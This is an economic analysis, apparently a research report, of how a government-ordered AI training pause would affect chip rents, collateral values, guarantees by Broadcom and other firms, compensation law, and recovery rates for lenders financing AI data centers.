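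Anthropic has a lot of room to cut its prices. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. If its token price fell 63%, it would still take in about $2.50 per dollar of cost, so it could profitably serve another customer on a chip rented at today's rate. OpenAI has much less room. The Decoder reports that its gross margin was 33% in 2025, which means about $1.50 of revenue per dollar of cost. After a 63% price cut, it would take in only 56 cents per dollar of cost, and rents would have to fall 44% before it broke even on each sale. OpenAI expects margins of 52–67% in later years, which would make it less vulnerable.

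If labs tried to protect their margins instead, chip lenders would do worse. If chip rents halved and Anthropic passed on only that saving, its token price would fall by about 7%, because computing is a small part of what its customers pay. That would attract few new customers, so the spare chips would stay idle and rents would have to fall further.

Labs would probably cut token prices, because they would owe rent on their spare chips anyway. In Kingsley's model, electricity is only 3.7% of the cost of producing a token, so a lab with idle chips gains from selling tokens at almost any price. Its rivals would be in the same position.

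This would protect rents only once the labs were using all of their own chips. Until then, a lab would have no reason to rent a repossessed cluster, however good its margins were. In the first months of a pause, a lender might find almost no large renters for its chips, even if they could be used profitably for years.

### What growth in demand would do

A buyer who could wait would disregard those months of low rents. If customers' use at the old rent doubled every year and no new chips arrived, use would grow from 19 units to 51 in about 1.4 years, and rents would return to their old level. Across the whole market, use would grow from 64 units to 78 in three and a half months.

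The table estimates what the chips behind the specimen loan might be worth to this buyer by adding up what they would earn over their remaining four years. Running costs come from Kingsley's model, where they are about 13% of total cost. The calculation assumes that the old rent exactly covered total cost, ignores interest, and uses the example company's split. Because running costs stay the same when rents fall, the owner's earnings fall faster than rents do.

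| Elasticity (ε) | Rent falls at first | Value falls if customers' use doubles yearly | Value falls if it does not grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 9% | 45% |
| 1 | 63% | 15% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 23% | 99% |

If demand does not grow, the pessimists are right about the price. If demand doubles every year, even an 86% fall in rents lowers the chips' value by less than a quarter, because rents stay low for only a short part of the chips' remaining life. The resale price on the first day of a pause would therefore depend heavily on how much buyers expected demand to grow over the next two years.

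Demand for tokens would give some grounds for optimism about the value of chips and sites. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that this demand appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion. Even at the third quarter's slower growth rate of 47%, revenue would multiply by 2.7 in under eight months.

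But much of that growth came as labs released better models, which a pause would prevent. MacCarthy and Klaus think this matters little because existing models can handle almost all normal business uses. They note that spending on Fable 5, which they describe as Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, has leveled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools. If they are right that most customers don't need the best model, demand could keep growing without new models. But they also doubt that the recent surge in AI use can continue indefinitely.

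Labs would also get more tokens out of each chip over time, because the AI Futures Project expects human researchers to keep improving inference efficiency even if all computing has to serve customers. If ε is above 1, cheaper tokens attract so many new customers that labs need more chips. If it is below 1, labs need fewer chips, which adds to the glut.

Buyers would need confidence to pay for growth that had not happened yet, and they would need money, which many could not have borrowed in the credit market of late 2026. A lender who could keep the cluster for two years might recover far more than one who had to sell at once.

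### A halt that also stops inference

If the halt also covered inference, the chips could earn almost nothing lawfully until it ended. Some might run scientific simulations or graphics, but these markets are small compared with AI, and recent chips suit them less well. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that Nvidia has prioritized the faster, less precise arithmetic that AI uses over the high-precision arithmetic that many simulations need.

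The price would then depend on when buyers expected the halt to end. In the next table, buyers expect the same chance of it ending each year, rents return to normal as soon as it ends, and the chips continue to age while they are switched off. Storage costs and interest are left out.

| Chance each year that the halt ends | Fall in the value of chips with four years left |
|---|---|
| 50% | 34% |
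| 20% | 66% |
| 5% | 90% |

A halt that governments expected to last for decades would be close to the 5% row. The chips would keep some value, mostly because governments might change their minds.

### Fewer new chips and slower ageing

A pause would also change the supply of chips by slowing the release of new ones. This would help existing chips hold their value, and the size of the effect would depend on how fast chips normally improve.

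Del Sozzo and colleagues studied Nvidia's data-center GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025. Performance on the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI doubled every 1.43 years, while launch prices doubled about every five years, so the computing a dollar buys doubled roughly every two years. If rents fell in line with that, an existing chip's rent would drop about 29% a year. If progress slowed to half that speed, the rent would drop only 16% a year, and the chip would earn a third more over four years, enough to offset an initial 25% drop in rents.

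Rents departed from this path in 2026, rising as demand outran supply. But in a glut, tenants could be choosier, and the gap between old and new chips would matter more.

Slower ageing of chips would help lenders only in a long pause. Chipmakers have already designed the products they plan to sell over the next year or so, so a pause of a few months would hardly change their plans. They might also respond to a training ban by concentrating on inference chips, which would be bad for lenders holding older GPUs as collateral. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* already shows a trend in this direction, with the world's capacity to run AI agents growing 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026 while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Recent chips are evidently much better at running agents than their speed alone suggests.

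The same figures give reason to doubt the 1.4-year recovery. If computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, demand that only doubled each year would never catch up, so rents could recover only if buyers canceled most of their orders.

Finished chips would still exist if buyers canceled their orders. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, but that only around 16 million were probably in operation because installation takes time. If buyers had stopped ordering then, the supply of working chips could still have grown by 25%. In the example-company case at ε = 1, that increase would deepen the fall in rents from 63% to 70%.

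The stock of chips on its way to data centers may be larger now. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. In a pause, cloud companies might resell chips they had ordered but no longer needed. A lender selling a used cluster would then compete with sellers of unused chips of the same generation. Manufacturers could hold back stock, as Bitmain did in 2021, but only chips they had not yet delivered.

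### Bans on new data centers

American opposition to data centers could also limit supply. Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026, according to MacCarthy and Klaus. They cite one estimate that 41% of planned capacity is in states that back a pause on construction, and another that half of proposed additions nationwide are vulnerable to stricter local scrutiny.

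MacCarthy and Klaus think local bans on data centers could help AI companies. They quote a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion of related revenue. If companies are planning far more data centers than they can fill, local bans might prevent some of the waste. Scarcer computing would also give labs more reason to serve paying customers rather than train the next model.

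A construction ban would help lenders with a claim on finished sites less during a training pause than in normal times. A ban raises the value of an existing site only if somebody wants to build another, and labs with spare chips would have little need to. The ban would help these lenders more if demand for inference grew quickly, because labs would then run out of spare chips while the ban still prevented new construction.

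A shortage of powered sites could hurt a lender with a claim on the chips. When power is scarce, an owner wants as much computing as possible from each watt. On the trends Del Sozzo and colleagues describe, AI computing per watt doubles roughly every 1.6 years, faster than computing per dollar. The owner of a full site would therefore have a good reason to replace old chips with new ones. The old chips would reach a used market where buyers had no powered sites to run them in.

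In a glut, the owner would be in less of a hurry to replace old chips, because there would be spare room and power for them and new chips would be harder to justify. A construction ban might therefore shorten the working life of old chips in a boom, when room and power are scarce, but have little effect on it during a pause.

### Could foreign buyers support the price?

If only the United States stopped, labs abroad could still want chips for training, but the number of freed chips would be one obstacle to selling them there. Suppose frontier labs use 45% of American AI chips and free 45% of those, as the example company does. The freed chips would be about a fifth of the American total. Since the United States has roughly nine times as much AI computing as China, they would provide about 1.8 times China's total.

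China might be able to absorb that many chips eventually. Its stock would have to grow 2.8-fold, a similar increase to the world's total, which roughly tripled in 2025. But the chips would need sites and power when they arrived, and Chinese companies would presumably buy fewer new chips to make room for them. American lenders could export some of the surplus chips, though not in the few weeks after a default.

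Export controls are the larger obstacle. They limit how powerful a chip an American seller may ship to certain countries, including China. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the best chips with those that unrestricted sellers may export, and calculate that a recent rule change could reduce the gap from a factor of 23.6 to 3.54. A lender's older GPUs are more likely to qualify for export than its newest ones, so the looser rules would help with the collateral that is hardest to sell at home.

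A government that had just stopped its own labs for safety would probably tighten its rules on selling chips to China. Parrack argues that America's advantage over China comes mainly from its computing power, not from its labs being a few months ahead, and that this is why it can slow down without losing that advantage. Selling the freed chips to China would give the advantage away. Lenders who count on Chinese buyers are therefore assuming that Washington would strengthen its main competitor while pausing its own AI development.

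Friendlier countries are a better prospect, and some of their companies might not need to import the chips. If the pause applied to American labs but not to the chips themselves, a foreign lab could rent chips in American data centers, which would also save the lender the cost of moving them. But Congress could ban such rentals fairly easily, and it would have an obvious reason to if foreign labs began training frontier models in the United States.

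An international pause would remove foreign demand for training too. Foreign customers would still want inference, but labs in their own countries would have spare chips to serve them. Countries short of computing power could buy American chips, but a worldwide glut would leave few such countries.

### Chips, buildings and power connections

Chip rents could fall by more than half without emptying the buildings. In Kingsley's model, one megawatt of capacity needs about $39 million of chip racks and $11 million of building, power and cooling. The $11 million comes to about $1.5 million a year when spread over 15 years at the model's 11% cost of capital. A cluster whose revenue had just covered its full cost of $19.1 million a year would still bring in $7.1 million after a 63% fall. That would cover the $2.4 million of running costs and the $1.5 million for the building, power and cooling,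 but the chip lender would take most of the loss.

After an 86% fall, revenue would be about $2.7 million, barely enough to cover running costs. The chip owner might keep the machines on, but it could not also pay the building's full cost. A few years into a long pause, buildings would also begin to empty as chips wore out, unless customers' use had grown enough to justify buying new ones. A lender with a 15-year loan on a building therefore has to consider whether the first chips will be replaced, which a chip lender can ignore.

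Power connections should lose the least value, because they would still be valuable to other heavy users of electricity even if new data centers were banned. They could lose some, because part of their value comes from the wait for a new connection. If AI companies withdrew their applications, the queue would shorten and an existing connection would save its buyer less time.

The table gives the likely direction of prices compared with a market in which training continued.

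| Type of halt | Chips | Buildings | Power connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stops in the United States only | Down, with some support from foreign tenants and permitted exports | Steady or slightly down | Steady |
| Training stops everywhere | Down sharply at first, then up if inference grows and buyers cancel new orders | Slightly down, and further if nobody replaces worn-out chips | Steady or slightly down |
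| Training stops everywhere and the United States bans new data centers | Down, but less for chips already installed than for those without a site | Steady, or up if inference grows quickly | Steady or up |
| Training and inference both stop everywhere | Down by a third to nine-tenths, depending on how long buyers expect the halt to last | Down sharply | Down, to what other industries would pay |

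## Who covers the shortfall if the chips sell for less than the debt?

A lender can still get all its money back after a poor sale if another company has promised to cover the shortfall. Several of the largest AI loans have such a guarantee. Most of these guarantees come from companies that sell chips or computing, because the loans help pay for their products.

### The 2026 deal for Anthropic's chips

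In June 2026, investors led by the investment firm Apollo agreed to lend $34.5 billion to an SPV that buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The SPV draws the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and Epoch AI expected the total drawn to reach around $24 billion by summer 2027.

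Broadcom supports the senior notes but not the junior ones. The SPV's owner, an arm of Apollo, put in only about $800 million of equity, 张 reports in *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单*.

| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes (senior) | $6.0bn | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Yes | First |
| A2 notes (senior) | $24.0bn | 5.75% | Yes | First |
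| B notes (junior) | $4.5bn | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |
| Equity | $0.8bn | None | No | Last |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Broadcom has to pay only if a sale does not cover the senior notes, and it then pays the rest, up to a limit. In its quarterly report, Broadcom (2026) puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion. The exposure grows as the racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays its rent.

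That maximum is a gross figure because accounting rules require a guarantor to state the most it could owe before subtracting anything it would recover, as Cape Fear Advisors explains in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. None of the companies involved has published an estimate of what the used racks would sell for.

The deal depends heavily on Broadcom because the chips' value gives lenders almost no cushion. Debt makes up 98% of the money raised, compared with 62.5% in the xAI deal. If the racks are worth what the SPV paid for them and selling costs are 10%, a 5.6% fall in their price would leave too little to repay the senior notes in full without Broadcom's support.

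The next table illustrates a default after two years. By then, the SPV has drawn all the debt and repaid two-fifths of each layer, so it owes $18 billion on the senior notes and $2.7 billion on the junior ones. The racks lose their value evenly over four years, and the price drops are in addition to that depreciation.

| Further fall in chip prices | Sale raises, after costs | Broadcom pays | Senior recovery without Broadcom | Junior recovery |
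|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15.9bn | $2.1bn | 88% | 0% |
| 15% | $13.5bn | $4.5bn | 75% | 0% |
| 63% | $5.9bn | $12.1bn | 33% | 0% |

The rental formula gave the 15% fall when a lab with 15% of the market left, and the 63% fall when the example company moved most of its research computing to customers. With Broadcom's support, the senior lenders recover everything in all three cases. The junior lenders get nothing even in a normal market, because the chips lose value faster than the SPV repays its debt.

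If the racks lasted six years instead of four, the junior lenders would recover everything in a normal market but almost nothing if prices fell 15%. The dispute over how long chips stay useful therefore matters far more to them than to the senior lenders. If Anthropic defaulted during a long industry-wide pause, the junior lenders would probably lose nearly everything.

The junior noteholders might do better if Broadcom took over the lease, because it would then presumably owe the full rent, which repays the junior notes too. After a unilateral pause, Broadcom would have a good reason to do this, since it could rent the racks to someone else instead of selling them cheaply to Google, the obvious buyer. In an industry-wide pause, Broadcom might struggle to find a tenant, and a quick sale could cost it less.

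Broadcom could also argue that its support had not started if a court excused Anthropic from paying rent during a government-ordered shutdown, because Anthropic might then not be in default. Many guarantees rule out this argument by requiring the guarantor to pay regardless of the tenant's excuse, so senior lenders would need to check that theirs does.

### What Meta, Google and Nvidia have promised

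Meta's guarantee for Hyperion protects lenders if Meta decides to leave. The lease initially runs for only four years, with options to extend. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the site is worth less than a set amount, Meta has to make a payment, up to a cap. Investors therefore price the special-purpose vehicle's bonds much like Meta's own debt, according to 张.

This residual value guarantee would not help much if Meta went broke, since Meta is both the tenant and the guarantor. But Meta earns most of its money from advertising, which a ban on training would leave largely intact, so its guarantee is safer in an industry-wide pause than one from a company that sells AI chips.

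Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers that will house Anthropic's chips. They will lease the space to Fluidstack, a cloud company that will lease it to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the lenders' loss. At Lake Mariner, a site in New York State, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt.

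Google's support for each Lake Mariner building begins only when the building's lease does, which is when the developer, TeraWulf, delivers it. Until then, lenders rely on TeraWulf's promise to finish the work. A ban on new data centers that covered unfinished sites could therefore prevent Google's support from ever starting for some buildings. The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75% interest, and Epoch AI suggests that construction delays and the limits of Google's support are among the reasons for that rate.

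If Anthropic paused alone and stopped paying for finished data centers, Google could use them for its own AI. If every lab paused, Google would have less use for them, but it could cover the shortfall with its search advertising revenue.

Nvidia's agreement with CoreWeave is more like a promise to be the customer of last resort. Through April 2032, Nvidia has to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others, even if nobody has defaulted. The order was worth $6.3 billion when they signed it in September 2025. Nvidia's payments go to CoreWeave, so they help lenders by keeping their borrower in business.

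| Support | What it covers | If one lab stops | If training stops everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, for Anthropic's TPUs | A shortfall on the senior notes | Probably pays, or finds another tenant | Owes more while its AI sales fall |
| Meta, for Hyperion | A low site value if Meta leaves | Pays only if Meta leaves | The same, with most of Meta's income intact |
| Google, for Fluidstack's leases | Part of the loss from unpaid rent, once the lease starts | Pays, or uses the sites itself | Can probably pay, but needs the sites less |
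| Nvidia, for CoreWeave | Unsold capacity | Little to buy if rivals want the chips | Much more to buy while its own sales fall |

### What lenders charge for

Interest rates suggest that lenders put more trust in these promises and the tenants' contracts than in the chips. In Data Gravity's comparison of CoreWeave's loans, the interest rate was 2.25 percentage points higher with weaker customers than with a hyperscaler.

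If lenders expected to recover 90% of their money from the chips, they would lose only 10% in a default. The weaker customers would have to be 22.5 percentage points more likely to default each year to justify the extra 2.25 points of interest (2.25 ÷ 0.1). At 60% recovery, the gap would have to be only 5.6 points. The smaller gap is much easier to believe, so lenders were probably not counting on the chips to repay most of the debt.

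Default risk may not explain the whole gap, because life insurers' capital rules also push up rates on loans with weak ratings.

CoreWeave's borrowing rate also fell while its chips were losing value. Its first big chip-backed loan, in 2023, cost 9.62 percentage points over the benchmark, when H100s were new and scarce. By July 2025, H100 rents had fallen a long way, yet CoreWeave borrowed against a contract with OpenAI at 4 points over. The comparison is rough, because CoreWeave had a longer record by then and credit was easier to get. But if chip prices had been the lenders' main concern, the rate should have risen.

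The A2 notes and the junior notes in Anthropic's TPU deal have the same tenant and are secured by the same racks. The junior notes pay 2.75 percentage points more because they rank lower and lack Broadcom's support. Epoch AI therefore treats this gap as the most that the support could be worth to investors.

Junior lenders who expected to lose everything in a default would break even on that extra interest if the chance of default was about 2.75% a year, or 13% over five years. They presumably also wanted a profit for taking the risk, so they probably thought default was less likely than that. They do not seem to have charged much for the possibility of a long industry-wide pause.

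According to 张, some of the bidders could not see the finances of the tenant, Anthropic, before it filed for its share sale. Lenders protected by Broadcom could accept that more easily than the buyers of the junior notes.

### Wrong-way risk

Wrong-way risk is the risk that a guarantor is weakest when its guarantee is triggered. A homeowner would face it if the insurer's only assets were the houses next door. The insurer could pay for one kitchen fire, but a fire that burned down the whole street would destroy its assets along with the homeowner's house.

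A simple formula shows why this matters so much to AI lenders:

**Recovery rate = c + (1 − c) × g**

Here c is the share of the debt that the collateral covers, and g is the share of the remaining loss that the guarantor pays. This leaves out the cap on the guarantee. In the illustration of the TPU deal, the chips cover 75% of the senior notes after one lab leaves, so a guarantor that paid half of what it owed would still bring recovery to 88%. After the 63% fall in prices, the chips cover 33%, and the same guarantor would bring recovery to only 67%. An industry-wide pause makes lenders depend more on the guarantee and also makes the guarantee less reliable.

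Broadcom is exposed to Anthropic in several ways besides the June deal. In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for more of Broadcom's chips and networking equipment. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* reports that Broadcom supports the senior part, about $43.5 billion. That is 69% of the financing, compared with 87% of the debt in June, so investors are taking a larger share of the risk.

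Broadcom has also promised to lend up to $42 billion directly to Anthropic, which can use the loan only to pay rent under a separate equipment lease with Broadcom. The interest rate is 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. Rijo (2026) sets out the terms in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

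This loan could help Anthropic through a bad quarter, but it might not be available after a default. Anthropic warned that certain defaults could make much of the rent due at once and limit its use of the loan to pay that rent, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

The two guarantees and the loan total $114.5 billion, which is the most Broadcom could lose on them. It would lose that much only if Anthropic drew all the money, repaid none of it and left behind worthless chips. The total may also count some of the same chips twice. Broadcom (2026) had free cash flow of $13.7 billion in the quarter that ended on August 2, and at that pace it would take about two years to earn $114.5 billion.

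An industry-wide pause would slow that pace. Broadcom's five largest end customers accounted for about 45% of its revenue in the quarter to May 3. It had also committed to $128 billion of purchases that it cannot cancel, nearly all for its 2027 and 2028 financial years. If labs stopped ordering chips, Broadcom would still have to pay for the parts to make them.

Even a unilateral pause would carry some wrong-way risk if Anthropic were the lab pausing. Anthropic is likely to provide about a third of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027, according to trend.at's *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Chips* (2026). But the other two-thirds would continue, and Google or OpenAI might order more of Broadcom's chips to serve customers who left Anthropic.

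The guarantees could also grow much faster than the income behind them. Apollo (2026) announced that Broadcom's financing platform is meant to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing, and the June deal covers a little over one. If Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion per gigawatt, its guarantees for 20 gigawatts would total $580 billion, though Anthropic and other tenants would have repaid some of the early debt by the time Broadcom signed the last deals.

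S&P expected the June guarantee to slightly weaken Broadcom's credit. Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that the risk would rise if it did several such deals in a short time. Broadcom backed the $63 billion deal less than five months after its first guarantee.

Nvidia may go further than Broadcom. It is negotiating a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI, according to media reports cited by trend.at. Nvidia has far more cash than Broadcom, but AI chips bring in most of its revenue, and it has no software business comparable to Broadcom's.

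### Bond insurers in 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 is the best-known example of wrong-way risk. Bond insurers such as MBIA and Ambac had long guaranteed the debts of American cities and states, which rarely default and almost never all at once. In the years before the crisis, they also guaranteed mortgage-backed securities, which looked well diversified because they contained loans from all over the country. Then house prices fell nearly everywhere, and the insurers faced claims on many of these securities at once.

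Guarantees that had looked nearly certain to be paid lost much of their value in the financial crisis. In July 2008, the bank Merrill Lynch accepted $500 million to cancel a struggling insurer's guarantees on $3.7 billion of mortgage securities. Merrill did not lose the whole difference, because the securities still had some value, but it evidently preferred the cash to waiting for the insurer to pay. Ambac, another insurer, filed for bankruptcy in 2010.

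When rating agencies downgraded the insurers, the bonds those insurers had guaranteed lost value, including bonds from cities that were still paying on time. Investors in the A2 notes face a similar risk. If Broadcom's credit rating fell during an industry-wide pause, their notes would be worth less even if Anthropic kept paying its rent.

The comparison with bond insurers is too pessimistic in some ways. Those insurers relied mainly on premiums and investment income, and they had guaranteed debts worth many times their capital. Broadcom's software division earned $5.6 billion in operating income in the quarter to May 3, before some company-wide costs, and a training ban would not stop businesses from using that software. At that rate, the division would take a little over six months to earn the $12.1 billion that Broadcom pays in the table's worst case.

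Broadcom's support for the June deal is also capped, and the cap falls as Anthropic repays the debt. Bond insurers had no comparable way to get empty houses back into use, but Broadcom can limit a loss by taking over the lease, which would let it pay over several years instead of all at once.

On these figures, Broadcom could probably honor the June guarantee even in an industry-wide pause. It is much less clear whether it could honor guarantees on 20 gigawatts while paying for parts it no longer needed. Lenders who joined the platform early would also have to compete with later lenders for Broadcom's money, unless their contracts gave them priority.

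### Would the US government owe compensation?

If a government ordered the halt, creditors might ask it to cover their losses. In the United States, they would rely on the Fifth Amendment, which requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts are much more willing to award compensation when the government seizes property than when it restricts what owners may do with it.

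A wartime case suggests that the US government might not have to compensate chip lenders for losses from a pause it ordered. In 1942, it ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping that the miners would dig for metals the military needed. The owners sued for their losses. Almost 16 years after the order, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that the government owed them nothing, because it had not taken over the mines or their equipment.

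For most restrictions, courts weigh how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and what kind of action the government took. This test comes from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above the station. The owner lost the case, partly because it could still earn a reasonable return from the station.

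A lender whose chips could still run inference would have a similar problem. It would also struggle to show that a ban had upset its reasonable expectations, since AI companies have warned publicly that governments might need to stop dangerous training.

Owners have a stronger claim when a rule leaves their property with no economic use. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the state had barred a man from building on two beachfront lots. The Supreme Court held that a total loss generally requires compensation, unless existing property law already ruled out the use. But the Court said that owners of movable property, unlike landowners, should expect that new rules might make it worthless. That remark mainly concerned goods made or held for sale, so the owner of a rented cluster could argue that it does not apply.

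The length of a halt would matter too. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, because the land would regain its value when the ban ended. The chips behind the specimen loan would not regain theirs. After 32 months they would have only 16 months of useful life left, so their owner could argue that a temporary ban had permanently destroyed two-thirds of their value.

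| What the government does | Likely compensation |
|---|---|
| Bans training but allows inference | Probably none |
| Bans new data centers | Probably none, if the land has other uses |
| Shuts down existing chips for years | Uncertain, with a stronger claim for buildings and land that have no other use |
| Seizes the chips | Market value |

If the government seized the chips, the lender should get part of the payment. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the government took unfinished boats from a builder that had broken its contract. Suppliers who had not been paid for materials had legal claims on the boats, and the Supreme Court held that the government had to compensate them for the value of those claims.

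A payment at market value might still not cover the debt. If Congress banned training in January and bought the chips in June, the government and the chips' owner would argue about whether the price should reflect the ban. For the specimen loan, a payment based on the pre-ban value of $8 billion would repay the lenders in full, while one based on the post-ban value of $3 billion would repay half. Compensation for a tenant's lost business would be even harder to get, because courts often deny claims for contracts that lose value as a side effect of government action.

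Congress could also pay more than the Constitution requires. Writing compensation into the law would make lenders' losses smaller and more predictable, but taxpayers would bear risks that the lenders had already charged interest for.

### What Germany paid its nuclear operators

Germany, for example, has compensated its nuclear industry for a state-ordered shutdown. In 2010, the government extended the lives of the country's reactors. But within days of the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, it ordered the oldest ones to stop, and that summer it passed a law to close the rest in stages by the end of 2022.

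The operators took the government to court. In December 2016, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the shutdown was lawful and was not an expropriation, so the state did not have to compensate the companies for all their losses. But it did owe them some compensation for electricity that an earlier law had entitled them to produce and that they could no longer generate in their own reactors, and for money they had invested because they trusted the 2010 extension.

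Germany and the companies didn't settle the amount until March 2021, when Germany agreed to pay about €2.4 billion and the companies dropped their lawsuits. The Swedish company Vattenfall received €1.4 billion of it, roughly 30% of the €4.7 billion or so it had sought as a foreign investor in a separate case before an international tribunal.

A similar outcome would do little for a chip lender. Suppose the lenders on the specimen loan recovered 60% of the debt from the chips and lost $2.4 billion. Compensation for 30% of that loss would bring them $720 million, but if it arrived ten years later, it would be worth about $366 million today at a 7% interest rate, raising their recovery from 60% to 66%. The borrower might also have the first right to the money, unless the lenders' claim on its assets covered government compensation.

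The German ruling would help lenders most if a government had first encouraged companies to build. A lender who financed a cluster because Congress had promised not to restrict training for five years would have a much better argument for compensation than one who lent while Congress was debating a ban. The ruling does not bind American courts, but lawmakers designing a halt could use the same principle.

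### A public cloud

Researchers at Vanderbilt University have proposed that the state instead turn stranded data centers into a public cloud. The government would own the computing capacity and could offer it to universities, public agencies and others. This would give lenders a new buyer when the usual ones had left.

How much a government purchase helped the lenders would depend on the price. In the earlier example of a fire sale, outsiders would pay $3 billion for the chips behind the specimen loan, and the lenders would recover 45% after selling costs. If the government paid $5 billion, they would recover 75%. But if the government knew that nobody else would pay more than $3 billion, it could offer just over $3 billion, and the lenders would have little choice but to accept.

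The proposal suits a ban on training better than a halt that also stops inference. Under a training ban, the government could still use the chips to run existing models and scientific work. If inference stopped too, the government would be paying for chips that almost no one, including the government itself, was allowed to use.

A public cloud could also hurt lenders whose collateral the government didn't buy. If it offered cheap AI services to businesses, they would buy less from the labs, and rents on the remaining chips would fall further. Giving computing to researchers who couldn't otherwise afford it would avoid this, because it would take chips off the market without drawing customers away from the labs. Lenders with a claim on a building and its power connection would have the most to gain, because the government would need both to run the cloud, even after replacing the first chips.

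## How large would creditors' losses be under each kind of pause?

If no guarantor or government covers the shortfall, creditors' losses depend on how far chip prices fall and how soon lenders have to sell. In a one-year pause on training, a lender who could wait might get all its principal back, while one who had to sell immediately might lose more than half.

### Selling at once

After selling costs of 10%, the $8 billion of chips behind the specimen loan would normally bring in $7.2 billion, or 1.2 times the $6 billion debt. If the tenant defaults and the lenders sell at once:

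**Recovery rate = 1.2 × (1 − fall in chip prices), up to 100%**

The table applies this to price falls from the earlier illustrations.

| Situation | Fall in chip prices | Sale raises, after costs | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab with 15% of the market leaves | 15% | $6.1bn | 100% |
| All labs move research computing to customers, who respond strongly to lower prices (ε = 2) | 39% | $4.4bn | 73% |
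| The same, but customers respond less (ε = 1) | 63% | $2.7bn | 45% |
| Training and inference both stop, with a 5% chance each year of restarting | 90% | $0.7bn | 12% |

After the 15% fall, the lenders have a cushion of only $120 million, and a three-month search for a buyer would use up more than that. After that, each further percentage point off the price adds $72 million to their losses.

A lower loan-to-value ratio would greatly reduce creditors' losses. If the lenders had advanced 62.5% of the chips' cost, as the lenders in the xAI deal did, they would recover 88% of their loans after a 39% fall in the chips' value and 54% after a 63% fall.

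In the two middle rows, resale prices fall as far as rents. A buyer who expected rents to recover would pay more, and how much more would depend on the length of the pause.

### How the length of a pause changes the loss

Suppose the chips would normally earn $2 billion in rent a year for their remaining four years, ignoring interest and running costs. If a pause cuts rents by 63% for one year, the chips lose about $1.3 billion of income, or 16% of their value. The lenders lose money only if the chips' value falls by more than 16.7%, so selling the chips for their full remaining value would still repay the lenders.

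The next table extends this to pauses of other lengths, assuming that buyers know when the pause will end, have enough money, and expect rents to return to normal immediately afterwards.

| Length of pause | Value falls if rents drop 63% | Recovery rate | Value falls if chips earn nothing | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 2% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| Six months | 8% | 100% | 13% | 100% |
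| One year | 16% | 100% | 25% | 90% |
| Two years | 31% | 82% | 50% | 60% |
| Four years | 63% | 45% | 100% | 0% |

Six weeks, the minimum length of Anthropic's training delay, is about 3% of the chips' remaining life. Even if the chips earned nothing in that time, they would lose about $230 million of value, less than the $1.3 billion cushion.

A simple formula gives the longest pause that lenders could sit through without losing principal:

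**Longest pause without a loss = break-even price fall × remaining life ÷ fall in rent**

For the example loan, this period is almost 13 months if rents fall by 63% and eight months if the chips earn nothing. Both periods would be half as long if the chips had only two years of life left and the debt was still 75% of their value.

Because of interest, lenders can recover their principal and still lose money. If they took over the chips and rented them out through a one-year pause and the three years after it, they would collect about $6.7 billion, more than the $6 billion of principal. But if the debt carried 7% interest, they would still be about $0.5 billion short at the end.

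### When can lenders wait?

Lenders would usually do better to keep the chips and rent them out than to sell at a price that assumes the pause will never end. After a 63% price fall, they could sell the chips for $2.7 billion after costs. The rent, again discounted at 7%, would be worth $5.6 billion today if the pause lasted one year and $2.5 billion if it outlasted the chips. Renting is therefore the better choice if the lenders see more than about a 5% chance that rents will recover after a year. This assumes they can find tenants from the start, which could be hard while the labs have spare chips of their own.

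Many lenders can wait. Investors in most credit funds cannot withdraw their money until the loans mature, according to Global Finance. The funds' own borrowing is also modest. Business development companies, which make many private loans, have about one dollar of debt for each dollar of equity, according to the economist Jason Furman's *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (2026). By contrast, some holders of risky mortgage assets in 2007 had borrowed 30 to 40 times their equity or more, much of it overnight.

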